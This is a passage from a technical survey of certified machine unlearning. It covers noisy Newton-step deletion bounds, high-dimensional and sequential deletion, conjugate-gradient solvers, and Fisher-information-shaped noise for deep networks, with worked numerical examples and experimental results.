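The constants matter in practice, though. The full m / n term is 4mL² / (λn), so with L = λ = 1 it reaches the tolerance of 0.01 when m is n/400, or 2,500 of the million examples. Part of this error would remain even without noise. If 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give 500 heads and someone deletes 100 heads, retraining on the rest estimates the probability of heads as 44%. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems no method can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data within the tolerance, even if it stores every retained example.

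Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, kept the Newton algorithm and its noise and tightened the analysis of the test loss. Near its minimum, a smooth loss rises with the square of the distance, whereas the earlier proof used the distance itself. Their bound is of order

1/n + (m/n)² + d·m⁴ / (ε²n⁴)

The noise term is the square of the old one, so the capacity still scales as n / d^(1/4), with a better constant. The part without noise improves more. If every constant is 1, it reaches 0.01 at about m = n/10 instead of n/400.

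Regehr and colleagues also bound how accurate any unlearning method can be. Retraining from scratch has an excess loss of order 1/n + (m/n)², and another method can at best multiply the second term by e^(−2ε/(d+2)), which is 0.998 for 1,000 parameters and ε = 1. A Newton step can therefore be faster than retraining but not meaningfully more accurate. It matches the accuracy of retraining as long as its noise term stays below (m/n)², which means m below about εn / √d. For a million examples, 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, that is about 10,000 deletions. Beyond that point the noise dominates, and the Newton step gives a less accurate model than retraining.

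### As many parameters as examples

These results treat L, M and λ as fixed numbers, but Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime* that λ cannot stay fixed when d grows along with n. For example, in logistic regression on 10,000 examples with 10,000 features, scaled so that every input has length about 1, the loss on one example curves only along that example's input. Its only curvature in other directions comes from its share of the penalty on large weights. The 10,000 inputs are spread over 10,000 dimensions, so the whole dataset has a curvature of only about 1 in a typical direction. A sensible penalty is therefore also about 1 in total, and each example's share is 1/n.

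When λ is proportional to 1/n, the factor λ³n² in the denominator of the residual bound scales as 1/n, so the bound grows as m²n. For a single deletion from these 10,000 examples, the bound is of order 10,000, while the weight vector has a length of only about 100. The bound still holds, but adding enough noise to match it would destroy the model.

Zou and colleagues analyse this case by letting n and d grow in a fixed ratio. They assume normally distributed inputs and let the certificate fail on a small fraction of datasets, because a guarantee for every possible dataset would need unlimited noise. In this setting, deleting one example moves the retrained weights by a distance that doesn't shrink as n grows. For m deletions, one Newton step leaves a residual of order √(m³/n), and two steps leave one of order m³/n, up to logarithms. In their logistic regression simulations, with between 904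 and 5,705 parameters, the residual after one step fell as 1/√n, as predicted. After two steps it fell as 1/n^1.5, faster than the rate they proved.

How small the residual must be depends on the noise. Zou and colleagues require a certificate with δ = 0, so the probability of any set of models can differ by a factor of at most e^ε between unlearning and retraining. Gaussian noise cannot satisfy this because the ratio between two shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit in the tails. They instead use isotropic Laplace noise, which Guo and colleagues offer for δ = 0. Its density is proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖ / r), where r is the bound on the residual. Shifting the centre by r changes the exponent by at most ε, so the density changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

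But this noise is about dr / ε long, because there is far more volume farther from zero. Gaussian noise with σ = r / ε is shorter by a factor of about √d.

Noise of length v changes the predicted log-odds for a new input by only about v / √d, because the input has length about 1 and points in an essentially random direction relative to the noise. The table shows the results for n = d = 10,000, one deletion and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

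| Newton steps | Residual r | Length of Laplace noise | Change in log-odds | Length of Gaussian noise | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

After one step, the Laplace noise is as long as the weight vector. A change of 1 in the log-odds turns a 50% prediction into 73% or 27%. A larger dataset doesn't help, because r falls as 1/√n while the extra length grows as √d, and the two cancel. Zou and colleagues therefore conclude that one step is not enough and two are. Their case against one step rests on an upper bound and simulations, and they don't prove that the residual must be this large.

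Pandey and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the paper by Zou and colleagues, reach the opposite conclusion with the same residual. They keep the Newton step but change the definition, so that telling the unlearned model from the retrained one must be at least as hard as telling whether a single draw came from N(0, 1) or N(ε, 1). Gaussian noise with σ = r / ε meets this requirement in any number of dimensions, because the two noisy distributions differ only along the line between their centres. The noise then changes a prediction by about r / ε, which shrinks as n grows even after one Newton step.

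They ran simulations with n equal to d, between 500 and 5,000, and measured the difference in loss on new test points between the unlearned and retrained models. With Laplace noise after one step, the difference stayed flat as n and d grew. With Gaussian noise it fell roughly as 1/√d, whether they deleted one, five or ten examples.

The comparison uses the same ε in both definitions, but equal values don't give equal protection. At ε = 0.75, an adversary who accepts a 5% risk of accusing a retrained model catches an unlearned model at most 10.6% of the time under the δ = 0 definition. Under the Gaussian definition, the limit is 18.5%. To bring it down to 10.6%, the developer would have to lower the Gaussian ε to about 0.40, which takes 1.9 times as much noise. This hardly matters at 10,000 parameters, because the Laplace noise is 100 times as long as the Gaussian noise before that adjustment.

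The developer gives up some protection against rare events. With the Gaussian ε at 0.40, an adversary who tolerates only one false accusation in a million can catch at most about 6.6 unlearned models in a million, compared with 2.1 under the δ = 0 definition. Whether avoiding this loss is worth an extra Newton step depends on how much the developer worries that an adversary will occasionally identify an unlearned model with certainty.

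Pandey and colleagues attribute the need for more than one step to the older definitions of certified removal in general, but the problem is limited to definitions that don't tolerate the tails of the normal distribution. Any definition with a fixed δ above zero does tolerate them. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* uses the ordinary (ε, δ) certificate with Gaussian noise, also with d proportional to n, and proves that one step is enough when each release has its own certificate.

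The extra step is also needed because of the shortcut, not because of strict certificates themselves. Regehr and colleagues prove that, for smooth and strongly convex losses, the best achievable accuracy is the same with δ = 0 as with a positive δ. Retraining meets both standards without noise.

The high-dimensional theory allows far fewer deletions at a time than n / d^(1/4). The one-step result of Pandey and colleagues requires the number of deletions, m, to grow more slowly than n^(1/4), which is about 30 for a million examples. Taken literally at a million examples, Zou and colleagues' formula for the number of steps gives three steps for 9 deletions and four for 31, and the theory does not cover 99 or more. With a million parameters as well, n / d^(1/4) suggests a capacity of about 30,000, but it uses a fixed tolerance, while these results require the error to vanish.

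The true limits are probably more generous than the proven ones. Zou and colleagues deleted up to 400 examples at once from a logistic regression trained on 25,000 film reviews with 12,610 word features. The residual after one step grew roughly in proportion to m, the number of deleted examples, while the proven bound grows as m^1.5.

Two practical points weaken the case for the method at this scale. The constants in the proofs are too large or too hard to compute for setting real noise levels. Zou and colleagues therefore set the noise in their experiments by retraining without each of 100 randomly chosen forget sets, taking the largest residual and scaling it up. This is a reasonable estimate, but it doesn't certify the unlearning. The time saved is also modest. Retraining these models with Newton's method took between 4 and 20 steps, so stopping after one or two saves between 50% and 90%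 of the work.

### Noise fitted to the retained data

The developer can also reduce the noise without taking more steps, because the noise only has to cover the forget sets that could have accompanied the actual retained data. Heinzler and colleagues use the term "retain sensitivity" for the largest error that such a forget set can leave.

The median shows how much less noise is needed when the noise is fitted to the actual dataset instead of the worst case. Suppose a dataset lists salaries between zero and ten million. In the worst case, where half the salaries are zero and half are ten million, one extra record can move the median by millions. In a realistic dataset with thousands of salaries near the middle, an extra record moves the median only towards its nearest neighbour. Differential privacy cannot adjust the noise to the realistic case, because a noise level computed from the dataset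 could reveal information about it. In unlearning, the two runs being compared can compute the noise level from the same retained data, so it is the same in both.

For the Newton step, this replaces the worst-case curvature λ, which usually comes from the penalty alone, with the actual minimum curvature λ_R of the retained loss. The required noise falls by a factor of (λ_R/λ)³. If the penalty contributes 0.001 and the data raise the minimum curvature to 0.01, the developer needs a thousandth of the noise.

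Heinzler and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on handwritten digits, after compressing each image to between 15 and 50 numbers by random projection. With a small penalty, noise set for the worst case reduced accuracy almost to chance, while noise set by retain sensitivity kept it close to the accuracy of retraining. Small penalties matter because tuning for accuracy often selects them.

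The compression was meant for models with more parameters than examples. In these models, some directions in parameter space have no data, so the curvature there comes from the penalty alone, λ_R equals λ, and the saving disappears. The method also needs the retained data at deletion time, so the developer cannot discard the dataset after training, which the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues allows. Because the noise level depends on the retained records, the certificate does not protect the people in those records.

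Isotropic noise is also wasteful because it treats every direction alike. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 in one direction and 1 in another, and the gradient residual can have length up to 1. The parameter error is the residual divided by the curvature, so it can reach 0.01 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one. Isotropic noise has to cover the larger error, so it has size 1 in both directions and raises the loss by about ½ × (100 + 1) = 50.5. Noise of size 0.01 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one raises it by about 0.5. Zou and colleagues suggest that the loss perturbation used by Guo and colleagues may benefit from this effect, since random terms in the loss shift the weights least where the curvature is high. Fisher forgetting similarly shapes its noise using an approximate curvature.

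### Repeated deletions

Deletion requests usually arrive over months, and each update starts from the result of the last one. Sekhari and colleagues left this case open. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* studies deleting examples one at a time, up to a fixed fraction of the dataset, with d proportional to n.

In the scheme of Guo and colleagues, residuals add up until the developer has to retrain, because each step uses only the deleted example's gradient and doesn't correct any gradient left by previous updates. The sequential method recomputes the gradient over all the retained data before each step, so each step moves toward the model that retraining on that data would produce. This accounts for the new deletion and corrects most of the error left by earlier steps.

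The number of steps depends on whether the developer may keep a private, noise-free copy of the model, and on whether the certificate covers each released model separately or the whole sequence of releases together. If the private copy is allowed, the next update can start from it. A stricter rule forbids the copy because it still contains traces of deleted examples, so the next update has to start from the published, noisy model.

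| Starting point of each update | What the certificate covers | Newton steps | Noise per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private noise-free model | Each release | 1 | 1/√n |
| Private noise-free model | Whole sequence | 2 | √T / n |
| Published noisy model | Each release | 2 | 1/n |
| Published noisy model | Whole sequence | 3 | √T / n |

T is the number of deletions, and the noise levels omit logarithms. The case with a private copy and a separate certificate for each release is like a single deletion, and one step with noise of 1/√n is enough.

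A certificate for the whole sequence needs more noise because an adversary can combine the evidence from every release. If each of T models is off by at most τ, the sequence is off by up to √T · τ, so the noise has to grow by a factor of √T, which is about 17 for 300 deletions. When T is proportional to n, residuals of 1/√n would require noise of constant size on every parameter, however large the dataset. A second Newton step shrinks the residual to about 1/n, so the noise still shrinks as about 1/√n after the factor of √T is included.

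When an update has to start from the published model, it must also remove the noise in that model. Noise of 1/√n on each of d parameters has a total length of about √(d/n), which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, and it puts the starting point about as far from the target as the deletion itself does. If each release has its own certificate, two steps are enough, because the second reduces the residual, and with it the noise, to 1/n, which makes each published model a good starting point for the next update. If one certificate covers the whole sequence, the factor √T raises the noise back to about 1/√n, and the update needs a third step.

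An experiment with 1,200 examples, 300 parameters and 300 successive deletions shows this feedback. For ε = 1, δ = 0.000001 and a certificate covering the whole sequence, the theorem sets σ at about 0.15, which gives a noise vector of length 2.6. At the 300th deletion, the update started from a published model that was on average 2.8 away from the new retrained model, so most of the distance was noise from the previous release. One Newton step cut the distance to 0.12, and it was about 0.00002 when the algorithm accepted the result. The method then added fresh noise and published the model.

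The paper also proves that these step counts cannot be lower in general, given the prescribed noise levels and tolerances. If the gradient check still fails after the last permitted step, the algorithm switches to gradient descent. A separate experiment, with datasets of n = 600 to 4,800 examples, measured the largest amount by which the published model's test loss exceeded that of a model retrained without noise. This gap fell roughly as n^−1.4 when each release had its own certificate and as n^−0.9 when one certificate covered the whole sequence, close to the theoretical rates of n^−1.5 and n^−1.

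The certificate for a whole sequence of releases guarantees only that they reveal little more than a developer would by retraining after every deletion and adding the same noise. Two consecutive retrained models also differ by the influence of the example deleted between them, so someone who compares releases can still look for that example in the difference. The certificate begins with the first model after a deletion, so it doesn't cover comparisons with the original model. The theory also assumes that nobody chooses what to delete after looking at a released model.

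### Solving for the step without the Hessian

The sequential method uses conjugate gradients to solve Hs = g for each Newton step s, where g is the gradient on the retained data, and then subtracts s from the parameters.

The search starts at s = 0. Each round moves along one direction by the amount that reduces the error most, then uses the remainder g − Hs to choose a new direction that doesn't undo the earlier progress. Each round multiplies H by a vector once. For logistic regression, the algorithm multiplies the vector by the data matrix, scales each entry by that example's p(1 − p), multiplies by the transposed data matrix, and adds the penalty term. With 1,200 examples and 300 parameters, this takes about 720,000 multiplications. Forming the Hessian takes about 54 million even if the code exploits its symmetry, as many as 75 rounds of conjugate gradients.

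A problem with two parameters shows why so few rounds can be enough. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 1 in the other, and g = (1000, 1), so the answer is s = (1, 1). Conjugate gradients reach about (1, 0.001) after one round and the answer after two. Gradient descent needs a step size near 1/1000 to avoid overshooting in the steep direction. In the flat direction, each iteration then closes a thousandth of the remaining gap, so it takes about 4,600 iterations to come within 1%.

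The sequential method solves for the step approximately, stopping once the remainder is small enough to put the step within an eighth of the permitted residual. Under the paper's assumptions about the data, the number of rounds then grows only with powers of log n.

*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* compares the method with gradient descent on the same task, again with 1,200 examples, 300 parameters and 300 deletions in a row. Each update started from the published model, and the certificate covered the whole sequence. Gradient descent used about 125 times as many arithmetic operations with a line search, which tries out step sizes as it goes, and 132 times as many with a fixed step size. Across ten repetitions, 14 of the 3,000 deletions failed the gradient check after three Newton steps and needed the fallback, and the totals include that extra work.

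This test deliberately used difficult data, with inputs that vary far more in some directions than in others. As in the two-parameter example, this slows gradient descent badly and suits conjugate gradients, so the ratio would probably be smaller on data with more even curvature.

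## Fisher forgetting: noise shaped by the Fisher information matrix

The certificates in the previous sections require a convex loss and a manageable Hessian, which deep networks lack. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tried to extend the noisy Newton step to these networks. They replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix and used the same matrix to set the amount of noise in each direction in weight space.

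### The Fisher information matrix

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to changes in its parameters. For a classifier with training inputs x₁ to xₙ, it is

F = Σᵢ E_y [ gᵢ(y) gᵢ(y)ᵀ ],  where gᵢ(y) = ∇ log p(y | xᵢ)

and the average E_y runs over labels y drawn from the model's own prediction for xᵢ. (The empirical Fisher uses the training labels instead and can be a much poorer guide to curvature.) An outer product of a vector with itself is never negative in any direction, so F isn't either.

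In the coin example, the gradient of the log-likelihood is 1 − p for a head and −p for a tail. At p = 0.6 the average squared gradient is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24, so the sum over 100 tosses is 24, which equals the second derivative of the loss. The Fisher matrix and the Hessian are also equal for logistic regression, apart from the penalty on large weights, because the log-odds are a linear function of the weights.

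Because a network's outputs are not linear in its weights, the Hessian is the Fisher matrix plus a second term, as Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. That term is the sum over all examples of the residual (the gap between the predicted probability and the actual label) times the second derivatives of the network's output.

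The Fisher matrix and the Hessian can differ even in the smallest possible two-layer network. Let the coin's log-odds be a product u·v, with u = v = 0.637 to give 0.4055 again, and delete one head. Raising u and lowering v by the same small amount a lowers the product by a². This reduces the loss, because a lower product fits the retained tosses better. The true curvature in this direction is −0.4, which can make a Newton step move towards a maximum. The Fisher matrix gives zero curvature instead, so it cannot be inverted. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity.

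The missing term is small when the model fits its training data closely, because every residual is then near zero. But with the usual classification loss, the Fisher matrix shrinks too. If a network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.99, the residual is 0.01 and the factor p(1 − p) in the Fisher matrix is 0.0099. So the missing term need not be small compared with the Fisher matrix, even when the fit is almost perfect.

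### Trading accuracy against divergence

Golatkar and colleagues measure forgetting with the KL divergence, the average log ratio between two probability distributions, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An (ε, δ) certificate is stricter than a limit on this average because it limits the log ratio for nearly every outcome.

Their objective, which they call the Forgetting Lagrangian, is

E[ L_r(S(w)) ] + λ · KL( S(w) ‖ S₀(w′) )

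Here w is the trained model, w′ the retrained model, L_r the loss on the retained data and S the unlearning procedure. S₀ is a procedure that doesn't use the forget set, such as adding noise. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller divergence.

Nobody can compute the divergence between the distributions of networks that two training procedures might produce. Golatkar and colleagues prove that it is at most the average divergence between pairs of runs that share a random seed, and therefore their starting weights. If both models in a pair receive Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, their divergence is ½ΔᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between their weights before the noise is added.

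Suppose the retained loss is quadratic with Hessian B, and the leftover error Δ is random with covariance Σ_h. The noise raises the loss by ½tr(BΣ) on average, and the average divergence is ½tr(Σ⁻¹Σ_h). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives the condition for the best noise:

ΣBΣ = λΣ_h

In a single direction with curvature b, typical error s and noise σ, the two costs are ½bσ² and ½λs²/σ². The first grows with the noise and the second shrinks, and their sum is lowest where they are equal, at σ⁴ = λs²/b. If the error is the same size σ_h in every direction, the noisy Newton update is

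S(w) = w − B⁻¹∇L_r(w) + (λσ_h²)^(1/4) · B^(−1/4) n

where n is a vector of independent standard normal numbers.

Noise raises the loss less in flat directions, so they get more of it, even though the error here is the same size in every direction. Because of the fourth root, a direction with 10,000 times less curvature gets only ten times as much noise. Shaping the noise still reduces the rise in loss considerably when a few directions are steep and most are flat. If one direction has a curvature of 10,000 and 99 others have a curvature of 1, equal noise everywhere raises the loss about 25 times as much as shaped noise with the same divergence.

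### The full method on a small problem

When training stops early, the Newton step moves the weights to the wrong point, because retraining would also have stopped before reaching the minimum. Suppose a weight starts at 0, the training loss has its minimum at 1, and training stops when the weight reaches 0.632. Without the forget set, the minimum is at 0.8 and the curvature is 10% lower, so the same amount of training would bring the weight to 0.475, whereas the Newton step moves it to 0.8.

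For quadratic losses, Golatkar and colleagues derive an exact correction. It uses the curvature of the full data to run the training equation backwards from 0.632 to the starting point, then runs it forwards on the retained data to 0.475. As training time grows, the correction approaches the Newton step.

Golatkar and colleagues tested the backwards-and-forwards correction, with noise, on a logistic regression in which one class formed two clusters and the task was to forget one of them. The problem was small enough to train 100 times with different random seeds, so they could compare the distributions of the unlearned and retrained models directly. The distributions overlapped almost completely, with a divergence below 1 nat. Training had stopped after ten passes over the data, and they call the correction critical to the result.

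### Why the deep-network method has no Newton step

The full Fisher matrix of a network is as large as its Hessian. Golatkar and colleagues mention a Kronecker-factored version as a better approximation, but in their experiments they kept only the diagonal, one number per weight. They found it too inaccurate for the Newton step and good enough for the noise. For deep networks they therefore dropped the step and kept the noise:

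S(w) = w + (λσ_h²)^(1/4) · F^(−1/4) n

A diagonal matrix ignores interactions between weights, which can make the Newton step far too long. Suppose 100 weights each have a curvature of 1 and every pair interacts with strength 0.99, as can happen when their inputs are nearly identical. If the gradient pushes all of them equally in the same direction, the true curvature along that direction is about 99. The diagonal matrix has a curvature of 1 there, so the step is about 99 times too long.

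When the noise in each weight is independent of the others, the average rise in loss, ½tr(BΣ), depends only on the diagonal entries of B, so the developer can calculate it from the diagonal. But the diagonal doesn't identify combinations of weights along which the loss is nearly flat, where the developer could add much more noise.

Without the Newton step, forgetting depends on stable training and on noise. Training is stable if two runs with the same seed that differ by a few examples end up close together, and the noise has to cover all of the distance that remains between them. In the coin example, leaving out the step multiplied the required noise by about 600.

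Golatkar and colleagues shorten that distance by pretraining the network on a separate dataset. Both runs then start from the same weights and fine-tune for a limited time, which gives them less opportunity to diverge. The guarantee doesn't cover the pretraining data, just as Guo and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover the public features they rely on.

The method also calculates the Fisher matrix from the retained data alone, and it adds the most noise to the weights that matter least for that data. This works well for deleting a whole class. Golatkar and colleagues trained two digit classifiers from the same seed, one with 5s and one without. Some filters in the first had specialised in 5s, and others were identical in both. A filter used only for 5s has almost no Fisher information once the 5s are gone, so the noise destroys it. If the developer deletes only 100 of the class's images,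 the same filters are still needed for the rest of the class, and the noise cannot selectively remove what the network learned from those 100.

The exponent also changed in practice, and an appendix reports that F^(−1/2) worked better than F^(−1/4) for the noise. The optimality condition ΣBΣ = λΣ_h suggests a reason. The exponent −1/4 follows from assuming that the leftover error is equally large in every direction. If the error variance is instead proportional to the inverse curvature, with training runs drifting further apart where the loss is flat, the noise covariance is proportional to B⁻¹, which is the F^(−1/2) version.

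### What the noise did to image classifiers

Golatkar and colleagues used two sets of 32 × 32 images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, and Lacuna-10, which they assembled, has the faces of ten celebrities. They pretrained a small convolutional network on a related dataset with 100 classes and fine-tuned it on the ten-class set. Then they removed either 100 images of one class or the whole class. The table gives averages over three seeds.

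| Deleted data | Model | Test error | Error on retained data | Error on forget set | Information bound (thousand nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | Retrained | 14.6% | 0% | 19.3% | |
| | Fisher noise | 19.8% | 8.0% | 23.3% | 33 |
| One CIFAR-10 class | Retrained | 21.1% | 0% | 100% | |
| | Fisher noise | 23.7% | 2.6% | 100% | 458 |
| 100 faces of one person | Retrained | 10.3% | 0% | 15.3% | |
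| | Fisher noise | 14.5% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 3.3 |
| All faces of one person | Retrained | 18.4% | 0% | 100% | |
| | Fisher noise | 21.0% | 3.3% | 100% | 13 |

The first pair of rows is the main test of forgetting individual images. The forget-set error of 23.3% is near the target of 19.3% and far from the original network's 0%. But the network loses a lot of accuracy for the removal of 100 images from a training set of 50,000. It classified every retained image correctly before the noise and gets one in twelve wrong after it, and its test error rises by about five percentage points.

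The close match on the forget set also doesn't hold in the other experiments. On faces, the noisy network misclassifies 8.0% of the deleted images, compared with 15.3% for the retrained one, so it still classifies them more accurately than it should. With a small ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, the error rates on the deleted images are 16.0% for the noisy network and 25.2% for the retrained one.

When a whole class is deleted, the retrained network's test error rises because the test set still contains that class. Fisher noise reaches 100% error on the class with less harm to the retained data. Simply replacing the class's row in the last layer with random numbers also gives 100% error on the class and 0% on the retained data, but it leaves in place everything the other layers learned from the deleted images. Error rates alone therefore can't show that a network has forgotten a class.

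### What a bound of 33,000 nats guarantees

The information bound is an upper limit on the KL divergence. Golatkar and colleagues prove that this divergence limits how much information, on average, any method can extract from the weights about the forget set.

A limit of 33,000 nats excludes very little. An uncompressed 32 × 32 colour image takes up about 17,000 nats, so the bound rules out the weights storing all 100 deleted images pixel by pixel, but would allow about two of them. For the whole class, the bound of 458,000 nats is the size of 27 uncompressed images. Whether the forget set was in the training data is a yes-or-no question whose answer takes at most 0.69 nats, so the bound does not protect against someone who wants to know only that.

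If the whole bound came from the distance between the two models, their centres would be about 260 standard deviations of noise apart. Balle and Wang's exact condition for the Gaussian mechanism allows a distance of about a seventh of one standard deviation at ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The noise would have to be roughly 1,800 times larger to meet this condition, and the present noise already lowers test accuracy by five points.

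Even the result on the small logistic regression is weak by the standard of certified removal. At a divergence of 1 nat, an attacker who starts from even odds can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one up to 85% of the time. A certificate with ε = 0.5 limits this to about 62%.

A large upper bound doesn't prove that a lot of information remains. The proof compares two runs with the same seed, as if the attacker knew the starting weights and the order of the training images. Someone who doesn't know them faces a much wider range of possible retrained networks, so the true divergence may be far lower. For the logistic regression, Golatkar and colleagues measured the divergence between the full distributions, so its figure of under 1 nat is not the same kind of measurement as the 33,000 nats for a network.

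Golatkar and colleagues also computed each network's bound from a single seed, although the theorem calls for an average over many. And the formula needs the retrained model's weights, so a developer who wants to avoid retraining can't calculate the bound, although a researcher can in an experiment.

The noise itself adds to the divergence because the unlearned and retrained models receive slightly different noise. The method computes the Fisher matrix at the trained weights, which the forget set helped to determine. A 10% difference in variance adds about 0.002 nats per weight, or more than 2,000 nats across a million weights.

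### Relearning the deleted images

Error rates can miss information that a network still stores, so Golatkar and colleagues measured how quickly each network relearned the deleted images. They trained it on the full dataset, including the forget set, and counted the epochs until its loss on the forget set fell below a fixed threshold. If the loss fell almost at once, the weights probably still held information about those images.

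The experiments compared Fisher noise with four simpler methods. One fine-tuned the network on the retained data, one trained it to do worse on the deleted data, one gave the deleted images random labels, and one replaced the deleted class's row in the last layer. These networks all quickly returned to perfect performance on the deleted data. The networks with Fisher noise took longer, closer to the time a retrained network needed.

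This is better evidence of forgetting than the error rates, but noise damages the whole network, as the 8% error on retained images shows. Some of the extra epochs may go into repairing that damage rather than relearning the forgotten images.

Golatkar and colleagues also looked at how confident the networks were. A retrained network is less confident about images it has never seen, but it still has some confidence. After training with random labels, the network's predictions on the deleted images were close to uniform, which makes these images stand out more than before. The researchers call this the Streisand effect. With Fisher noise, the spread of confidence was closer to that of the retrained network.

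### Finding the noise by optimisation

The diagonal Fisher matrix depends on gradients at a single point, and the loss of a deep network may change irregularly around it. Golatkar and colleagues therefore proposed a second method, which they call variational forgetting. It searches for the largest noise that the retained loss can tolerate, by minimising

E[ L_r(w + n) ] − λ log|Σ|

where n is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The first term measures the actual loss under noise of the actual size, and the second rewards larger noise in every direction. If the loss is quadratic, the best covariance is 2λB⁻¹. This is again proportional to the inverse curvature, like the F^(−1/2) noise that worked best in the Fisher method.

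The results were similar. After forgetting 100 CIFAR-10 images, the variational network had a test error of 20.9% and a retained error of 8.8%. Its information bound was 22,000 nats, lower than the Fisher network's, which suggests it had forgotten more. But its error on the forget set was only 6.3%, against a target of 19.3%, which suggests it had forgotten much less than the Fisher network. The experiment used three seeds and the results differed widely between them, so we can't tell from it which measure is more accurate.

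The search must be repeated for every trained model and forget set. *A unified PAC-Bayesian framework for machine unlearning via information risk minimization* (2021) proposes learning one rule that maps a trained model and a forget set to an unlearned model, so that one optimisation serves many requests. In *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020) take a related approach to Bayesian models, which keep a probability distribution over their parameters. They minimise the KL divergence between the distribution after unlearning and the one that retraining would give, and test this on logistic regression and Gaussian processes.

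### Later uses of Fisher-shaped noise

A few months later, the same researchers, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), brought back the step in *Forgetting Outside the Box*. They attribute the loss of accuracy on the retained data to the distance between the original and retrained networks, which the noise alone had to cover. They also report that Fisher noise itself may produce the Streisand effect.

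The new step treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights near the pretrained starting point, an approximation known as the neural tangent kernel. It moves the weights only in directions that leave the approximate predictions on the retained images unchanged. The approximation also gets around the zero-curvature problem in the u·v example. A network with more weights than training examples has many directions of zero curvature, where the Hessian gives no information about where retraining would end up, but the linear approximation does give an endpoint. After the step, the method adds noise with covariance λF⁻¹ to cover the approximation's errors.

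This method outperformed Fisher noise on every measure, but only on tiny datasets of 500 training images, 25 of which had to be forgotten. The step needs a square matrix with one row for every pair of retained image and class, and here that matrix has 5.6 million entries. For 50,000 images in ten classes, it would take up a terabyte.

*Forgetting Outside the Box* partly addresses the enormous information bounds by considering an attacker who can only submit images and read the outputs. Two networks can have very different weights but nearly the same outputs. The bound for this attacker depends on the difference in outputs instead of weights, and it was orders of magnitude smaller at the same accuracy. The protection depends on the number and choice of queries, since queries that use the deleted images reveal more than queries that use unrelated ones.

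*Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks* (2020) moved further from Fisher noise. It trains the weights exposed to user data to minimise a quadratic loss, for which a Newton-type step is accurate, and then adds a small amount of noise of equal size in every direction.

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used the noise-only version as a baseline. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) describes the method as a Newton-style step with Fisher noise that reduces to the noise alone for deep networks. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) reports that the original implementation needed a huge amount of memory, and replaces its Fisher estimate with one that needs less. The method is also slow, because computing the exact Fisher diagonal requires a separate gradient for every image and every possible label. With 100 classes, one pass over the data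 takes as many gradients as 100 epochs of training. This may be why Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, found that it took more than twice as long as retraining on a 100-class dataset. The method also still loses accuracy. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, reported 88.8% test accuracy on a small dataset, compared with 94.8% for retraining.

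Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Hsu and colleagues describe as a scalable version of Fisher forgetting, shrinks the weights that have much more Fisher information on the forget set than on the training data as a whole. Unlike Fisher noise, this targets the deleted examples directly, but it adds no randomness to hide any influence that remains.

Recent work on memorisation gives some support to putting noise in flat directions. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) describes experiments that forced a ResNet-20 to memorise meaningless images with random labels, computed each layer's exact Fisher matrix and kept only the part of the weights along its largest eigenvectors. It links memorised data to directions with little Fisher information, which get the most noise in Fisher forgetting. But a network memorises retained examples as well as deleted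 ones. If both memories lie in flat directions, noise there will erase both, which would fit the rise in retained error from 0% to 8%.

The clearest guarantee for curvature-shaped noise applies to linear models. Doikov and Koloskova take one or more Newton steps and then add noise with covariance σ²B⁻¹, where B is the sum of aaᵀ over the retained inputs a. Because B depends only on these inputs, it is the same for unlearning and retraining, unlike a Fisher matrix computed at the trained weights.

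They measure the remaining error Δ by √(ΔᵀBΔ), which is the combined change in the model's linear predictions on the retained examples. If this is at most r, noise with

σ = (r / ε) · 2√(2 ln(2/δ))

gives an (ε, δ) certificate for ε below 1 and the small values of δ in normal use. The noise changes the prediction on a typical retained example by about σ√(d/n), however uneven the curvature is. With 10,000 examples and 100 parameters, that is a tenth of σ.

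The proof covers logistic regression, including cases where the original and retrained models are far apart. In those cases the method adds curvature to the Hessian while the gradient is large, which keeps the early steps from overshooting. It also needs B to be invertible, so there must be at least as many retained examples as parameters, and deep networks usually have far more parameters than examples. For nonlinear models, Doikov and Koloskova suggest using the Hessian at the starting point instead, but their convergence proof doesn't cover those models.

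## Empirical Fisher: building an inverse curvature from training gradients

Golatkar and colleagues left the Newton step out of Fisher forgetting because the diagonal of the Fisher matrix was too inaccurate for it. A usable step needs the interactions between weights, and therefore the inverse of a full matrix or at least of large blocks. The empirical Fisher makes that inverse much cheaper to compute. For n training examples it is

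F̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, taken with its actual label instead of one drawn from the model's predictions.

### Adding one gradient at a time

Adding an outer product ggᵀ to a matrix A changes it in only one direction, so the inverse also changes in a simple way. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the result:

(A + ggᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − (A⁻¹g)(A⁻¹g)ᵀ / (1 + gᵀA⁻¹g)

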